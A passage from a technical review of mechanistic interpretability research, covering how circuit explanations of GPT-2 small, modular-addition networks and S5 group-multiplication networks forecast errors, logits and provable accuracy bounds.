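If the errors come from heads outside the circuit, adding the right heads should make the circuit reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to Wang and colleagues' circuit, each consisting of one head at one kind of position, such as the last word or the first occurrence of the subject. Their search rewarded reproducing errors and penalized both circuit size and any drop of more than half a percentage point in agreement on correct answers. It selected 63 additions.

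The researchers then tested the circuit, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors. Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Similar random additions raised error agreement to at most 41.3%. Raising the score of the subject's name on every prompt raised it to 20.4%, with the same drop in correct agreement. The improvement therefore depends on these particular heads and can't be explained by a general push toward the wrong name. The drop in correct agreement may be somewhat larger than this test suggests, because it was 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts.

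Even the repaired circuit predicts the network's answers less accurately overall than the rule does. The circuit agrees with the network on about 98.7% of the new prompts, while the rule, which always predicts the correct name, agrees on 99.1%. But unlike the rule, the circuit can predict errors. By calculation from the same figures, the original circuit gave the wrong name on about 202 prompts, and the network was also wrong on 32 of them (16%). The repaired circuit gave the wrong name on about 445 prompts, and the network was also wrong on 169 of them (38%). Since the network errs on fewer than 1% of all prompts, a wrong answer from either circuit is a useful sign of a network error, and the repaired circuit identifies five times as many of these errors as the original.

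This gain comes from running a larger subgraph, with 89 combinations of head and position instead of 26. Nobody has given the larger circuit a description as simple as the original three steps, so a person still can't read a sentence and use the circuit to predict an error.

### How the object changes which name wins

The repaired circuit did let the researchers trace why some errors occur. In one example, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The three-step description doesn't mention the bone, so it predicts the same completion whatever object Courtney gives.

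The object does affect the network's answer. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on about the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on the 137 errors that the repair had newly reproduced. When they inserted only the altered S-inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the network on 120 of them.

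Next, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from the word "snack", and left the rest of the sentence the same. The circuit now chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but prevented the S-inhibition heads from responding to the change, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. Most, but not all, of the object's effect thus passes through the S-inhibition heads.

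A second route begins at the indirect object's name. Attention depends on how well a query, computed at the word that receives information, matches a key, computed at the word that supplies it. Five first-layer heads alter that name's key, so the name movers retrieve less of the name and the negative name movers retrieve more. Inserting the altered keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

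These experiments explain errors that the researchers already knew about. They did not establish why a bone affects the S-inhibition heads differently from a snack, so researchers can't yet use the trace to predict which other objects will cause errors. The trace does support uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object matters and that the original circuit leaves out the heads responsible.

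*Failure by Interference* (2025) gives a similar account of why language models fail to balance parentheses. Only some components reliably favor the right token, and errors occur when the unreliable ones outweigh them. A circuit chosen because it supports correct answers could easily omit the unreliable components.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 name prompts, each with one of eight objects. The network failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255. These rates aren't comparable with the 884 errors above, because any continuation other than the right name counted as a failure. Some of the 42 may be ordinary phrases such as "the keys to the house".

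Removing the part of GPT-2 small's activity that the researchers suspected of causing its errors lowered accuracy on the 45 prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%. They had used a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activity into parts, and found one that was on average 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatically generated label referred to cryptographic keys, which suggested that the model was taking "keys" in the wrong sense and that this confusion was interfering with the name task. If so, removing that part should have restored the right answers.

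Moghadasi and Ghaderi could still predict failures from the network's activity without knowing the cause. They trained a simple classifier on the residual stream at layer 8. In about 93% of pairs containing one failed and one successful prompt, it rated the failed prompt as more likely to fail. They attribute most of this success to the word "keys", which is visible in the prompt. Predicting failure whenever the object is "the keys", and success otherwise, would have been correct on 278 of their 300 prompts (92.7%), although that rule was derived from the same 300 prompts.

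## Networks that add numbers modulo a prime, and formulas that misstate their outputs

Researchers can test GPT-2 small on only a tiny fraction of possible sentences, so when an explanation fails on new sentences, they can always suspect that those sentences were unusual. Small networks trained on modular addition remove that doubt, because researchers can run them on every possible input. Modular addition divides the sum by a fixed number, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, where the modulus is 12, 10 + 5 = 3 because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3. Researchers usually choose a prime modulus p, such as 59 or 113.

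A network that adds modulo a prime p takes two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and gives a logit to each of the p possible answers. With p = 59 there are 3,481 input pairs and 205,379 logits, so researchers can compare any formula for the logits with every logit the network can produce. The published formula for one type of network described the logits of such a network less well than a rival formula did, even though the task is reputed to be the field's best-understood case. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the algorithm as "fully reverse-engineered".

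### What is left to forecast

The trained networks discussed here add every pair correctly, so we can predict their answers without an explanation of how they work. An explanation can only help predict other things, such as the size of the logits. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. If noise disturbed the network, it would get the sums with the smallest margins wrong first. An explanation might also predict what happens when researchers remove part of the network, or how networks with a different width or modulus will turn out.

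In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that describing a component by listing its output for every input provides "zero understanding" of how it works. The method also requires more computation as the modulus p grows, since doubling p quadruples the number of input pairs.

### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. They were studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, begins to answer new ones correctly. They worked out an algorithm from the trained network's parameters and activity, and other researchers later named it the clock.

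The network places the numbers on a circle. Consecutive numbers may sit one step apart, as on a real clock, or any other fixed number of steps apart. That number of steps is the frequency f. If k = 2πf/p, the number a sits at angle ka, which the network stores as cos(ka) and sin(ka). It then adds the two angles by means of two standard identities:

cos(k(a+b)) = cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb)

sin(k(a+b)) = sin(ka)cos(kb) + cos(ka)sin(kb)

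Finally, it compares the result with the angle kc of each candidate answer c. It multiplies the two cosines together, multiplies the two sines together, and adds the products. By a third identity, the total is

cos(k(a+b−c))

This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c. Taking the remainder needs no separate step because the circle wraps around.

On a single circle with p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network adds up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Two numbers that are neighbors on one circle are usually far apart on another, so only the right answer scores well on all five. In the clock formula, the logit of c is therefore a weighted sum of cos(k(a+b−c)) over the frequencies.

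According to the formula, a wrong answer that is off by d scores lower than the right one by the weighted sum of 1 − cos(kd). This gap doesn't depend on a or b, so all sums should have the same margin.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the five weights to the network's logits, and the formula then explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits. Replacing the network's logits with the formula's values lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The loss measures how far the predictions fall short of full confidence in the right answers, so the formula does the task better than the network it describes. Like the name circuit that outscored GPT-2 small, it leaves out something that makes the real network slightly worse.

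The clock account has correctly predicted the internal structure of other networks. Nguyen studied multiplication modulo 113, for which earlier researchers had found no small set of frequencies. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. A network that multiplies like a clock should therefore look simple once the numbers are ordered by exponent. After this reordering, 496 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer responded mainly to one frequency, compared with none before. In follow-up runs, about 80% of networks with other random starting values had the same mechanism.

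Forecasting training was harder. Nanda and colleagues defined measures of how much a partly trained network relies on the key frequencies, and these measures changed smoothly for thousands of training steps before the sudden improvement. But the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network, and acknowledge that they could not forecast when the improvement would come.

### The pizza algorithm

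The clock algorithm requires the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, because attention weights computed from one number can multiply information about the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks with p = 59 and with all attention weights fixed at the same value. These networks still learned to add, so they must have used another method.

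With fixed weights, attention can only average the two points on the circle. The midpoint between a and b is

cos(k(a−b)/2) × (cos(k(a+b)/2), sin(k(a+b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction that depends on the sum. The factor in front is the midpoint's distance from the center, negative if the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, and the regions closest to each line look like pizza slices.

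The direction is at half the angle the network needs, so the MLP layer has to double it. Zhong and colleagues show that absolute values are enough for this, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. An MLP layer can compute absolute values easily. The resulting pizza formula for one frequency is

logit of c ∝ |cos(k(a−b)/2)| × cos(k(a+b−c))

The pizza formula differs from the clock formula only in the first factor, which is 1 when a = b and shrinks as the two numbers move toward opposite sides of the circle. When they are nearly opposite, their midpoint falls near the center, and its direction is hard to determine. The pizza formula therefore implies small margins for pairs that are nearly opposite on the circles that matter most.

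Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing all but one circle from the network's representation of its inputs. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula implies. A network with ordinary attention, which they classified as a clock, had no such drops at particular differences. The formulas correctly predicted these effects of the intervention, but the clock formula was wrong about one detail. It implies that the right answer's logit is the same for every pair, but in the clock network with one circle left, this logit varied with a + b. The researchers suspected that the last step of the algorithm was imprecise.

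They also compared both formulas with all the logits of the fixed-attention network, again keeping one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%.

### Why the clock formula fits a pizza network

Yip and colleagues trained a network of the same design and compared the formulas with its logits while leaving all its circles in place. They report R², the share of the variance in the logits that a formula accounts for. The clock formula scored 0.98 and the pizza formula only 0.86.

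The pizza formula's score of 0.86 on the whole network is a weaker fit than it looks, because the two formulas overlap so much that the wrong one always scores fairly well. Yip and colleagues also isolated the part of the MLP's output that carries out the pizza algorithm. On that part alone, the pizza formula scored 0.99 and the clock formula scored 0.85, which is about what the pizza formula scored on the whole network.

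The difference arises because each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, but most also respond slightly to twice that frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles every angle, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on the first circle nearly coincide on the second. Their midpoint is therefore close to the center of the first circle but close to the edge of the second.

The neurons use an operation called ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. The absolute-value half produces the pizza term. The plain half contributes almost nothing at the main frequency, because the neurons' contributions cancel, but at the doubled frequency it adds a term proportional to

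−cos(k(a−b)) × cos(k(a+b−c))

The minus sign comes from the neurons shifting the second signal by half a turn. Since cos(k(a−b)) is close to −1 for nearly opposite numbers, the term favors the right answer where the pizza term vanishes.

For example, 40 and 8 differ by 32. At frequency 12 with p = 59, k is 12 · 2π/59, and the two numbers are 29 steps apart on a circle of 59 points. The pizza factor is |cos(16k)|, or about 0.03, so this circle contributes almost nothing to the choice of answer. The factor from the doubled frequency is −cos(32k), or about 1.

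Yip and colleagues' main network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. The table gives both factors, calculated from the formulas, for a difference of 32.

| Frequency | Pizza factor | Factor from the doubled frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.73 | −0.08 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| 22 | 0.98 | −0.91 |

If all four frequencies had equal weight, the pizza formula would give the right answer a logit of 2.08 for this pair and 4 for a pair of equal numbers. If, for illustration, the extra term had a third of the pizza term's weight, the two logits would become 2.34 and 2.67. The logits would then depend much less on a − b, so the clock formula would describe them well, even though most of the computation would still follow the pizza algorithm.

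Having many frequencies can have a similar effect. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes an idealized network whose neurons square their inputs. Each neuron's contribution contains the factor cos²(k(a−b)/2), which depends on the pair as the pizza factor does. But the average of this factor over all frequencies is the same for every pair of different numbers, and only pairs with a = b get a larger margin.

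Zhong and colleagues had already seen the doubled frequencies, which they called "accompanying pizzas." They suggested that these form early in training to make up for the weakness on opposite pairs. The formula in their appendix for these circles simplifies to the same term Yip and colleagues later derived. They left the term out of their main account because the three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three accompanying ones reached only 16.7%. But accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so a signal can change every margin and barely affect accuracy. Their 99% fit could not reveal the problem either, because it was measured by keeping one circle at a time, which removes the interaction between a circle and its companion.

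The labels "clock" and "pizza" can mislead for a related reason. Zhong and colleagues sort networks by distance irrelevance, which is the average spread of the right answers' logits among input pairs with the same difference, a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. Their pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Because the measure is a ratio, a network whose right-answer logits hardly vary can still score low if the little variation they have depends on a − b. A low score therefore doesn't show that the pizza formula describes the logits well. Researchers still use the measure, for instance in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026).

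Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) also question the clock label in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to all the neurons that share one frequency in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both the clock and pizza networks, these inputs formed the flat disc that results from averaging two points on a circle, and the neurons were most active when a and b were close together. They conclude that the clock's middle step, in which attention delivers the summed angle, doesn't occur naturally in trained networks. If so, the clock formula closely approximates the outputs of networks that don't run the clock algorithm.

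That conclusion may be too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues model each neuron's input as the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, but they note that a few neurons in the network with ordinary attention also respond directly to *a* + *b*, as a clock would. Across their trained networks, the two designs overlap heavily on distance irrelevance but differ strongly on Zhong and colleagues' other measure, which compares how sensitive the logits are to each input.

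### How the MLP layer doubles the angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP layer on all inputs and established that it doubles the angle. Yip and colleagues studied how it does so and found a pattern in its parameters. Each neuron has a phase φ, the angle on the circle at which its input is strongest. The phase of its effect on the logits is almost exactly 2φ, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

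The sum over the neurons therefore resembles a way of approximating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's phase determines where on the curve the network measures the height, and its weights determine the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral with a known value:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c))

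The integral runs once around the circle. Its value contains the full angle k(a+b), although the inputs contain only half that angle, so the formula explains why the angle doubles.

Yip and colleagues then measured how closely the real sum matches the integral. Running all the inputs gave an error of 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the frequency, where 1 is the error of always guessing zero. They also calculated an upper bound on the error from the parameters alone. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons and covers every input at once. The resulting bound is 0.48 to 0.70.

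| Frequency | Actual error | Provable error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The guaranteed bound is 11 to 16 times looser than the actual error because it treats every rectangle's error as if it had the same sign. In the network, some rectangles are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel. Yip and colleagues observe this cancellation but have no computationally efficient way to prove it, and they attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. The provable figure is more relevant to forecasting because it is the only one that can be derived from the explanation before anyone runs the network. The next section covers guarantees of this kind, called compact proofs.

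The guarantee also covers only the absolute-value half of ReLU, which produces the pizza term, and only at the main frequencies. It leaves out the doubled frequencies, so it doesn't yet bound the error in the network's actual logits.

### How often the pattern appears

Yip and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random starting values and in which pairs they trained on. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Another 27 each had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. The researchers limited most further checks to those first 100 networks, so there is less evidence about the other 51.

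Those 100 networks had 358 network-frequency pairs. In 295 of them (82%), the actual integration errors were all below 0.1. The median provable error for these pairs was 0.47, close to the best values for the main network. Individual features were less consistent. The output phase was reliably double the input phase at all key frequencies in 78 of the networks, and the phases were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

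The doubled frequency was the second-strongest signal in about 84% of neurons, usually with the half-turn shift that makes it compensate for the pizza term. This compensation is therefore probably widespread. But the R² values of 0.98 and 0.86 come from the main network alone, so they don't show how many of the other 150 networks have logits that fit the clock formula better.

### One scheme for both algorithms

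McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single procedure. They take the idea from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several small remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The range stops at 90 because the remainders repeat every 7 × 13 = 91 numbers.

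A prime modulus has no such factors, so the researchers loosen the requirement of exact remainders. At each frequency, a neuron is active for a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. If the modulus is 66 and the frequency is 11, all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6 land on the same point, so the groups correspond to exact remainders, but no two numbers share a point when the modulus is prime, so the groups are only approximate. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group, and the groups for several frequencies have only the right answer in common. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

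The account does make a forecast that the older papers did not, about the number of frequencies a network will use. McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies give the right answer a lead of at least δ times its own logit, with probability at least ρ, if the number of frequencies m satisfies

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For even odds of a lead of one tenth, this works out at 4 frequencies for n = 59 and 8 for n = 10,000. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks with p = 59 have 3 to 5. When McCracken and colleagues trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as they expected.

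The Chinese remainder theorem contributed little to this success. The proof represents the logits as a sum of cos(k(a+b−c)) terms, which is the clock formula with equal weights, so anyone who had that formula could have derived the same result. The proof also shows how many frequencies are enough, but not how many a network will use. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable representation of the input numbers use all the available frequencies, 29 for p = 59. Adding such a representation or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

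A preference for exact groups would be more distinctive, since the clock and pizza formulas give no reason to expect one. With n = 66, all the designs that McCracken and colleagues tested favored frequencies that produce exact groups. But the researchers saw early signs of this preference before they developed the approximate theory, so the theory didn't predict it. They had started from the idea that networks with composite moduli would use the exact theorem. After finding that many networks used just one exact-group frequency alongside others that didn't fit, they loosened the theory to cover both kinds. The preference has no implications for a prime modulus, where exact groups don't exist.

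The account predicts less about individual sums than the corrected pizza formula does. Its model of the logits has no term in a − b, so it gives 40 + 8 the same margin as any other sum and can't be used to predict which pairs a damaged network would get wrong first.

McCracken and colleagues found that signals at second frequencies become rarer as networks get wider. If those signals make a pizza network's logits resemble a clock's, the pizza formula should fit better in wider networks, unless those networks compensate in some other way. Researchers could test this by fitting both formulas to networks of several widths.

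## Networks that learn group multiplication, and explanations tested by proof

Yip and colleagues could guarantee only a loose bound on part of the addition network's error. Researchers have also used such guarantees to judge between rival explanations of networks that learn a more general task, multiplication in a finite group.

### Combining shuffles

There are six ways to shuffle three cards, counting the one that leaves every card in place. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as a single one of the six. If the cards start as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA. Each shuffle also has an inverse that undoes it. Apart from one technical condition, these properties make a set a group, and the result of combining two members is their product. Addition modulo a prime also forms a group, and the order of the two numbers makes no difference to their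 sum. The order of two shuffles can change the result, since swapping the last two cards first and then the first two gives CAB.

Most of the research concerns S5, the group of all 120 shuffles of five cards. A network takes two shuffles and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible products. Researchers can again run every input pair, since there are only 14,400. Most of the networks are simpler than transformers. Each of their 128 neurons adds a value that depends on one shuffle to a value that depends on the other, applies ReLU, and raises or lowers the logits based on the result.

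### Matrices or cosets

One explanation generalizes the clock algorithm. A representation assigns a matrix, a square grid of numbers, to each shuffle in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the product. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks store matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs, multiply them to get ρ(ab), and compare the result with every candidate answer c:

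logit of c ∝ tr(ρ(ab) × ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's main diagonal, and it is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice cos(k(a+b−c)), as in the clock formula.

Their main network relied on two representations of S5. The sign representation is 1 for a shuffle made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The traces from these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation cut the loss by 70%. The researchers could also recover the standard matrix of the product almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the component for this matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing, while removing the components for the matrices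 of the two inputs, ρ(a) and ρ(b), made no difference.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task but, apart from the sign representation, found no evidence that the networks store or multiply matrices. They argue instead that the neurons respond to cosets. The 24 shuffles that leave the top card on top form a subgroup, because combining any two of them gives one of the 24. Following each with the same further shuffle produces a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that put the top card at the bottom.

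Suppose a neuron tests whether the top card ends up at the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to some place p, and the second moves the card in some place q to the bottom, so the top card reaches the bottom exactly when p = q. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the five places in effect have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts the value of p from the value of q. A positive result means the top card is not at the bottom, and the network then favors shuffles that put it elsewhere. ReLU discards negative results, so other neurons have to cover those cases. The 25 combinations of card and place are enough to identify any shuffle.

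Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the one that best fit each neuron. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on shuffles of six cards, more than 99% of neurons showed at least some of the coset pattern.

The two explanations describe the middle of the computation differently but predict almost the same output. For the standard representation, the trace equals the number of cards that c and the right answer put in the same place, minus one, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce much the same logits. Chughtai and colleagues' close fit to the logits therefore isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

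Stander and colleagues also tested their explanation with interventions. If the explanation is right, reversing the sign of the values from one shuffle should stop them from canceling the values from the other, and accuracy did fall to 0%. Reversing the signs for both shuffles should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make each neuron a cleaner test, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

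These forecasts were correct, but they were not specific to cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. A group with a prime number of members has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only the identity, so these networks can't use cosets in this sense. Reversing one sign still reduced accuracy to 0%, reversing both left it at 99.7%, and taking the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. McCracken and colleagues extend the idea to prime moduli with approximate cosets, and expect networks to use them for every group. They have not tested groups between the extremes of modular addition and full sets of shuffles.

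### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn an explanation into a program, called a verifier, that reads a network's parameters and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false. A program that always returns 0% meets this requirement but is useless, while one that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but needs no explanation. A good explanation should allow a verifier to return a bound close to the true accuracy with far less computation. A record of the verifier's run is a mathematical proof, and a faster verifier gives a shorter one, so the result is called a compact proof.

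A compact proof, unlike mean ablation, assumes the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves out, so errors on different inputs can't cancel out as they can in a faithfulness score.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies what it attends to, so the transformer usually outputs the largest number.

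There are 16.8 million possible inputs, but a proof can avoid checking them all by using the fact that the output is a sum of separate paths through and around the head. Gross and colleagues show that they need to check only simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on all the simple sequences that correspond to a sequence with more distinct numbers, it is right on that sequence too. They get even shorter proofs by also using the finding that attention grows with the size of the number, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

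The table gives averages over the 151 networks. The last column estimates how many values each proof needs from the network because the explanation does not supply them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Check simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
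| Also approximate the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

More understanding shortens the proof but loosens the guarantee, because every simplification discards details, and the proof must then cover the worst case for them. Better understanding can recover some of the loss. The 70.2% guarantee uses the observation that some quantities hardly vary with one of the numbers they depend on. Without it, a proof of about the same length would guarantee only 34.9%. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tends to be tighter for networks that fit the explanation more closely.

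The savings matter most when there are too many inputs to run. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. Checking simple sequences took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, compared with an estimate of 99.5% from sampling.

### How small errors add up

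A proof's guarantee weakens quickly when the proof combines several approximations. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices, and increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7. Gross and colleagues separated out the main patterns in each matrix, leaving four remainders that look like noise. In their main network, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of the difference between the scores of neighboring numbers.

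Finding that figure required multiplying the remainders together, which is the work that a compact proof is supposed to avoid. It takes less computation to measure the size of each remainder (about 10, 4, 4 and 10) and multiply the sizes. But this method has to allow for each remainder amplifying the others as much as it can, so the bound rises to 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with this bound the explanation can't even guarantee that the network pays more attention to 63 than to 0.

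More careful methods give better bounds. One that multiplies some of the matrices gives 5.67, while a version that multiplies none gives 97. The gap between 1.85 and 97 exists because nobody has a short argument for why the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no such argument exists. If so, the problem is likely to be worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more layers.

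### One explanation for both findings

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S5, after finding structure that both earlier explanations had missed. Each matrix in the standard representation moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space the way its shuffle moves five cards. With four cards, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron's input measures how far along a fixed direction one of these points lands. The input is therefore the same for all shuffles in a coset, as Stander and colleagues found, and a combination of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that an input has this form exactly when both earlier descriptions fit it.

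Their main addition concerns how the neurons work together. All 25 combinations of card and place use the same direction, which means that they use the same five values for the places. If v is the value of a place, their formula for the standard representation reduces, apart from scale and a constant, to

logit of c = −Σ ReLU(v(q) − v(p))

The sum runs over the five cards. For each card, p is where the first shuffle puts it, and q is where it would have to be for the second shuffle to take it to its place in c. For the right answer, p = q for every card, so nothing is subtracted. For a wrong answer, the five differences between the values of p and q add up to zero, because the p's and the q's each include every place once. If the places all have different values, the differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and lowers the logit, even though ReLU discards the negative ones.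 If the neurons used different sets of values, the differences might not add up to zero, and a wrong answer could have nothing subtracted from its logit.

The formula also implies that every input pair has the same margin, as the clock formula does for addition. The verifier can therefore build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and find its margin by running a single pair. It then calculates how far the real network's logits could be from those of the idealized network. The real network must be right wherever the margin is larger than that distance.

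This verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run the network on every pair, and the advantage should grow with the group's size. These times exclude the search for the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times per network and kept the explanation that gave the best guarantee.

A verifier based on cosets alone guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. The coset explanation doesn't specify which values the neurons take on each coset, so the verifier had to assume the worst case. Wu and colleagues also could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation alone, because it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

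The new explanation also accounts for a failed prediction. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to arbitrarily learn one of the two representations of S5 that use 4 × 4 matrices, but networks learned the standard one much more often. The other needs at least ten points instead of five, so a complete circuit takes 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues already knew which representation was more common, so they explained this result after the fact.

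Theorists have since derived some of the structure from the training process. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied similar networks whose neurons square their inputs. They proved that, under simplified training, each neuron almost surely ends up using a single representation, with its input and output weights aligned much as Wu and colleagues observed, so these features can be predicted before training. But their full account of how the neurons together produce the right answer covers only groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

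### What a failed guarantee means

A guarantee over all inputs is the strictest kind of prediction, because it rules out exceptions even on untested inputs. For the S5 networks, as for the networks that add, such a guarantee is no more accurate than always predicting that the network will give the right answer. The verifier doesn't predict errors either, since the network may be right or wrong on a pair for which the verifier can't prove the answer correct. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, but got no meaningful result.

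Failure to prove a good guarantee can expose a false explanation. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without good guarantees and found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, the neurons used different directions, and in others, some of the 25 combinations were missing. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the explanation in one of these ways. Both earlier descriptions were also true of these networks, so checking those descriptions would not have revealed the problem.

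But a proof can also fail when the explanation is largely right. The coset pattern is real, but the guarantee based on it was 0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, because turning an informal explanation into a proof requires choices that the explanation doesn't settle. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates could allow for errors that usually cancel, but they would sometimes be wrong.

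## Why a circuit can pass its tests and still forecast badly

Researchers rarely have a mathematical guarantee for a circuit in a language model and usually rely on faithfulness scores instead. The name circuit scored well even though it lacked heads behind many of GPT-2 small's errors. Researchers have traced other failures to the test itself, to rival explanations that fit equally well, to datasets that mix several mechanisms, and to simplifications that hold only for familiar inputs.

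### Ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit runs

When researchers ablate the rest of the network, the circuit's heads compute as usual, but on inputs they would not receive in the intact network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. In one example, S2 hacking, ablation hid the second "Mary" from the name circuit.

Geng and colleagues asked whether ablation can make the worse of two circuits look better. They compared circuits of equal size so that neither benefited from extra components. They measured faithfulness by Kullback–Leibler divergence on 100 prompts. They then measured how well each circuit's answers matched the network's, right or wrong, on another 100 prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit that agrees less with the network gets the better faithfulness score.

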